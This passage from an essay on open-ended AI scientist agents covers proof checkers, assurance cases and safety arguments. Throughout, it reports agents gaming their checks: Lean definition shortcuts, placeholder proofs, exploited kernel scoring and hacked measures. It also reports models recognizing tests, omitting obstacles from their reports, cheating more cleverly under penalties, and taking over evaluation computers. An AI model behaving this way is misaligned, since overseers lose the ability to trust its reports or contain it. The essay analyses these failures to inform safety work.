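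Agents do take shortcuts of this kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. They also cite a study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs for using a placeholder that makes Lean accept the result without proof. The placeholder is easy to find, since Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. A changed definition doesn't appear in that list, because it changes what the theorem means rather than how the agent proved it.

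A better checker can block both tricks. In the *FrontierMath Erdős* test, the agent works in one isolated container, and a program called Comparator checks its proof in another. Comparator requires the theorem, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core. These checks would probably have stopped the 34 shortcuts. But Comparator needs a trusted statement to compare with, and an agent that chooses its own problem also writes its own statement.

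The trusted copy also doesn't help if it is itself wrong. In one project on the physics of gases, Lean accepted a theorem that a human reviewer noticed was true only because the class of objects it described contained nothing but the zero function. Long projects carry a particular risk because "statements drift" as agents repair their work, according to *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

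Agents can help find bad statements. When researchers used them to translate a verified compiler into Lean, the translation dropped two assumptions from a theorem about rounding numbers. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that after the agents failed to prove the theorem, they built a small counterexample that Lean confirmed, and the team repaired the statement. This works only for false statements. The theorem about gases was true but empty, so it has no counterexample. For such cases, *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares each result in a paper with its Lean version and marks mismatches for repair.

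Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important. First Proof, another test of AI systems on research mathematics, uses human referees who also consider whether a proof is new, clear and properly cited. In its second round, seven of ten problems received at least one passing grade. However, 30 experts had to read 39 submissions, and experts would have to repeat this work for every new system.

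### How far does the table explain the evidence?

How a system's output is checked explains its errors better than how broad the system is. Agents free to use any method have produced valid proofs, while a narrow tool for optimizing GPU programs reported speed-ups that didn't exist. In mathematics, Aletheia's language-model checker accepted 137 flawed solutions of a kind that the proof checker Lean would have rejected.

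For gaming, the effects of breadth and the check are hard to separate. In the study by Huang and colleagues, agents hacked their measures far more often on open-ended tasks than on task-specific ones. The open-ended agents also had more say in how their own results were tested, so either breadth or the looser check could explain the difference. The 34 Lean shortcuts suggest that a check can seem strict and still be open to influence. These results don't show whether agents attempt fewer tricks when the tricks can't work.

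The table is least useful for explaining novelty. *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on the same problems with the same check, and four solved nothing. The Navier-Stokes proof needed an unreleased model and an enormous amount of computing. A strict check can filter a capable system's output, and the TasteVal experiment with hidden scores suggests that it can also guide the search, but the model still has to come up with the ideas.

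The mathematical cases also fall short of fully open-ended research. People chose the Navier-Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis and the 68 conjectures, so each search had a fixed target. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them. The Purdue swarm comes closer to combining an open question with a strict check, but its researchers had not yet compared the Lean statements with the drafts.

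A cleaner test would give the same agents the same problems, once with Lean as the judge and once with only a language model, and have experts grade everything they submitted. The two Erdős projects approximate this, but they used different models nine months apart, and one selected hard problems while the other took every problem on the list.

### Where no strict check exists

Most of science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Fang and colleagues point out that in mathematics and program search, a system can test candidates almost for free as soon as it generates them. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A drug that works in a dish may fail in a patient, so even a perfect laboratory measurement would be only a rough check of whether the drug works in patients.

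People can sometimes build a stricter check by turning part of an open question into a score, as users of ERA and AlphaEvolve do. This takes a lot of work. The mathematicians Bäuerle and colleagues observed needed months, even though scores are easiest to write down in mathematics.

Another option is to separate the parts of a claim that others can check from the parts they can't. The experts who graded Kosmos's reports could redo its data analyses, and these held up much better than its interpretations. Readers who know which statements are analyses can rely on those more, but there is still no quick way to test the interpretations, which are usually the reason for doing the research.

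## What does the record show about using open-ended agents where mistakes are costly?

So far, mistakes by AI scientist systems have mostly wasted money and readers' time. Authors can withdraw a paper with invented numbers, and a company can retract a false claim of a speed-up. An agent that set drug doses or operated switches on a power grid could hurt people before anyone noticed the error. Researchers disagree about whether open-endedness is worth that risk and what evidence would show that such an agent was safe enough.

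### The case for open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. By definition, it could do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it would need knowledge that people don't have. They think a fixed set of human data is an inefficient source of that knowledge. The system would instead have to propose ideas, test them against evidence and build on the results, as scientists do. They also argue that people will need new solutions to manage the risks of such powerful AI.

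Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who helped build The AI Scientist, has long argued for open-ended search. He also worked on POET, which evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that learn to cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's agents solved environments that agents trained directly on them could not. POET's agents learned useful skills on terrains that nobody would have chosen as practice for the final one. If major discoveries depend on similar detours, a search aimed straight at a target will miss some of them.

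The record only partly supports using open-ended agents where mistakes are costly. People set the targets that led to the largest confirmed results, such as the Navier-Stokes equations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that people using Claude have since announced a Lean proof of another such target, the Riemann hypothesis. The agents could use almost any method to reach these targets. When agents picked their own questions, as in the wetland studies, their choices overlapped heavily. Future systems may explore better, but there is little evidence yet that letting agents choose their own targets brings benefits large enough to justify extra risk in a hospital.

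### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman asked whether people can control a creative search predictably without losing what makes it useful. Every restriction on the search rules out some bad results and possibly some good ones, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that open-ended systems bring risks of their own because they keep changing, and that developers have to build safety in from the start. A system that passes a test may behave differently a few months later.

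Hughes and colleagues largely agree, although they advocate open-endedness. They call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. They also say that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Feedback from people during the search could partly help, but people can only respond to what they see, so the system would also have to point out unexpected and important results.

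The learnability condition in their definition of open-endedness offers no protection where mistakes are costly. If people can no longer follow a system's output, the system stops counting as open-ended to them, but the condition does not make it slow down.

### A system that explains and does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to avoid the problem by building a system that isn't an agent. They call it Scientist AI, although it is very different from the AI scientist systems described so far. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another weighs those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Developers would train it to explain what it observes, using an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. It would therefore have no goal that a misleading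 answer could advance.

Such a system could still help plan experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. For experiment B, the chances are 60% and 50%. On average, running A yields about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, and running B yields less than 0.01. The system only has to supply the four probabilities. Comparing the experiments is simple arithmetic, and a person can decide whether to run A.

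Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. The limit would have to be very low for a busy agent. An agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each just under a limit of one in a million, would cause one harmful event every 100 days on average.

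The main criticism is that science requires acting. Observation can show that two things go together, but without further assumptions it can't show which causes the other. Scientists find out by changing one and seeing what happens to the other. Critics add that systems that can't experiment will learn more slowly than those that can, so laboratories that build agents will stay ahead.

The first half of this criticism can be answered well, because people or robots could run the experiments and give the system the results, which would carry causal information no matter who ran the experiments. The point about speed is harder to answer, since every experiment would have to wait for someone else to approve and run it. A system that doesn't act could also still cause harm. If asked how to cure a disease, it might describe a plan that includes building a powerful agent, and someone could follow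 the plan.

The 2025 paper on Scientist AI is a research plan with no test results, so the record doesn't show whether the system would work better than open-ended agents where mistakes are costly. If its probabilities were accurate, Scientist AI would address some of the faults found in agents, particularly Kosmos's overconfident interpretations. But those probabilities would be hard to calibrate, because a system that answers new questions of every kind has no reference set like the solved protein structures used to check AlphaFold.

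Bengio and colleagues say developers who build agents anyway can make an agent less dangerous by limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can do, or shortening how far ahead it can plan. The record suggests that such limits reduce the damage from bad behavior more reliably than they prevent it. The AI CUDA Engineer had a very narrow job and still exploited flaws in its scoring, but it could produce nothing worse than a bad GPU program.

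### Leaving the choice of experiment to people

Builders of co-scientists take a more practical approach, in which the system proposes hypotheses and a person decides what to test. Fang and colleagues describe a future for biomedicine in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to which result, while scientists choose the experiments. This arrangement limits the damage from mistakes, because a bad hypothesis does nothing until somebody acts on it, and a drug that fails in a dish wastes only some laboratory time. It also keeps the search fairly open, because the system can still suggest things that nobody had considered.

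However, the person's choice is a weak check on whether an idea is right. Chemists reviewed the plan for Molecule.one's 384 experiments and missed the incompatible ingredients that spoiled nearly all of them. The mistake did little harm because the experiments were tiny reactions in a robot's tray. The safety of co-scientists comes largely from later stages, such as cell tests, animal studies and clinical trials, each of which can stop a bad idea before it reaches many people. An agent that ran equipment directly would have no such stages after its decisions, and a person approving thousands of them a day could not examine each one.

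### What an assurance case needs

An assurance case has to define the use by stating which decisions the system makes, what it can change, and who can stop it. It also has to give a failure rate for that use and a reason to expect the rate to hold when the tasks change.

For rare failures, a simple calculation shows how much testing this takes. Suppose each trial independently fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

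$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures. If the developer fixes the fault by changing the system, the count should arguably start again. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be too high for many jobs, since an agent that made 1,000 decisions a day would fail about once every ten days.

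No published test of an AI scientist system comes close to this. GPT-6 Astra had the best result in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its papers on the 15 open problems had numbers that contradicted its records. But with only 15 papers, the true rate of such contradictions could be as high as about 18%. The judge in PostTrainBench never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro for cheating, but 28 clean runs, one for each of the benchmark's combinations, would rule out only cheating rates above about 10%.

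A large company could afford to run 30,000 trials. At 14 hours per paper, the average in *Into the Unknown*, a thousand agents working in parallel would finish in less than three weeks. Checking the results is much harder. At three working days per paper, one person would need about 400 years. An AI judge would be faster, but if it catches only a fraction $d$ of the failures, finding none in $n$ trials bounds the failure rate at $3/(nd)$. Using a judge that catches 80% of failures would raise the requirement to 37,500 trials, and the developer would first have to show that the judge catches that many.

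### When the agent picks its own tasks

The rule of three applies only if the test tasks are like a random sample of the tasks the system will later face. This is roughly true for AlphaFold, at least for proteins similar to those already studied. An agent that picks its own tasks breaks this condition, because its choices determine which tasks it faces.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, but only 30 of them involve an unfamiliar kind of equipment. The failure rate on tasks with that equipment could still be nearly 10%. This matters little while such tasks are rare. But if the agent rates them as promising and spends a tenth of its time on them, its overall failure rate could be almost 1%, about a hundred times the 0.01% bound that the test seemed to establish. The trials set no bound at all for kinds of task that never came up in testing, and some of the new things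 an open-ended system produces may involve such tasks.

Running more trials doesn't fix this if they repeat the same few tasks. Thirty thousand runs on 100 tasks give a good estimate of how often the agent fails on those tasks, but still only 100 examples from which to judge how it would handle a new one.

Harder tasks may also change how models fail. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a study by Anthropic researchers in which models' errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. A consistent mistake is easier to guard against, because engineers can find its cause and block it. With scattered errors, they have little to go on besides a failure rate, and a rate measured on easy tasks won't hold for hard ones. Kinne objects that the study's method needs a known right answer for each task, so it can't show how models fail on open-ended work, where governance failures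 occur. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to most attempts to measure a failure rate.

The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behavior, and that it thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. This affects narrow uses too, but there developers can often make the test identical to the real job, which is much harder when the agent has not yet chosen its job.

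### An argument from limited capability

AI companies argue for the safety of their general models without a measured rate of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that the company had in the summer of 2026 and presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered the right threats. The main advantage of this format is that outsiders can challenge each claim separately.

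METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

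An argument from limited capability can be sound. If a model can't carry out a long covert plan, nobody has to estimate how often it would try. This avoids the problem of finding comparable trials, but the argument gets weaker as the model improves. Anthropic lists a limitation of its own case, the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale. The skills that make a research agent useful, such as planning for days and getting around obstacles, are largely the ones it must lack for the argument to hold.

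The margin may already be small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much more access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR reviewed in 2025, tried to cover future models within a stated scope. This is useful, but someone has to notice when a new model falls outside that scope.

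Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field isn't ready for formal safety cases of this kind. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence. An open-ended agent in a hospital or a power company raises a narrower question than a general model does, so a precise claim should be easier to write, but someone would still have to produce the evidence to support it.

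### Does the record carry over?

The systems with the worst results are already old, and defenders of open-ended agents can reasonably argue that the failures of weak agents are weak evidence about strong ones. In *Into the Unknown*, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's papers contradicted its own records, and that rate would have been a very poor predictor of GPT-6 Astra's.

But if a new model differs too much from older ones for their failures to count against it, their clean runs aren't evidence in its favor either, and the developer has to test again. Greater capability also doesn't improve every kind of behavior. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that training produces models which increasingly cheat for high scores and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating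 more cleverly. In the safety document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Plain errors may therefore become rarer while misleading reports become harder to catch, so a drop in detected failures doesn't by itself show real improvement.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Companies publicize discoveries and critics repeat stories like the edited time limit, so the famous cases are almost useless for estimating how often either happens. Tests that report every run, such as the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, are better evidence. But people chose the tasks in these tests partly because they were hard, so the failure rates may be too high for routine work.

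Even when published incidents are selected, one well-documented incident is enough to show that a fault can happen and that a safety case has to address it. For example, an engineer can decide that an agent shouldn't write its own completion checker without knowing how often agent-written checkers overlook missing work. But a lack of published failures is weak evidence of safety when the company decides what to publish. Examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

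The last objection is that research in a sandbox differs from medicine or infrastructure. People let research agents try strange things because failure there does little harm. A hospital would give an agent tighter instructions, fixed limits on doses and a nurse who could overrule it. Failure rates from research tests so can't simply be applied to a hospital, and they might well overstate the risk there.

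Some differences make agents riskier where mistakes are costly, though. A program that crashes can be run again, but a patient may not recover. Feedback is also slower, since a wrong dose may look fine for weeks. Sandboxes sometimes fail too. Christiano and Wiblin describe the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation. The ways research agents fail are more likely to carry over to other settings than their failure rates are. An agent that stops following a rule after seven hours of work could do the same in a power station, so an engineer would be wise to have the equipment enforce the rule.

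### Open search behind a strict check

A compromise is to let an agent search freely in isolation and use only the results that pass a strict check. The developer then needs to be confident in the check, which is usually much simpler than the agent and can stay the same when the developer switches to a new model. This already works for mathematics. A user doesn't need to trust the thousands of agents behind the Navier-Stokes proof, only Lean and the formal statement. It could also work for software with a precise specification, or for a component that engineers can test to destruction before they install it.

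The check has to be stricter when an agent submits more results. Suppose the check wrongly passes one bad result in 1,000, and each mistake is independent. The chance that at least one bad result gets through is about 1% if the agent submits ten of them, and 63% if it submits 1,000. The mistakes may not be independent, because an agent that finds a flaw in the check can pass every time, as happened in the kernel benchmark with programs that did nothing. Developers can limit submissions, or keep a final test that the agent never sees and use it once.

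No check in medicine is nearly as strict as Lean. A clinical trial is the strictest check available for a drug, but it takes years and can miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a given side effect still allows a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. Regulators can accept this because doctors keep watching for problems after approval and because the drug doesn't change. The second reason wouldn't hold for an agent that kept learning after approval.

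A strict check also covers only what its designers thought to include. The fusion controller kept the plasma stable, as specified, but put heavy strain on the machine. A test for whether a molecule binds to its target would pass a poison that binds well. Hughes and colleagues warn that an undirected search can create dual-use dangers like this, so some correct results need a separate decision about whether to release them.

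Checking the output also doesn't prevent harm during the search. An agent that only writes proofs can work in a sealed software container, but one that studies chemical reactions has to run some, and an experiment can cause an accident before there is a result to check. Hughes and colleagues say the danger is greater when an open-ended system acts immediately in its environment. Self-driving laboratories limit the danger by using tiny volumes and by having a program reject designs that the equipment can't handle, though a design that passes this check can still be dangerous.

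The middle course is least suited to jobs that require continuous action. An agent running a power grid can't wait for a proof or a trial before each decision. It could still do an open-ended search beforehand, in simulation, for a better control program, which engineers would then test and freeze. The grid would run on the frozen program, which is a narrow tool, while the agent searched for the next version.
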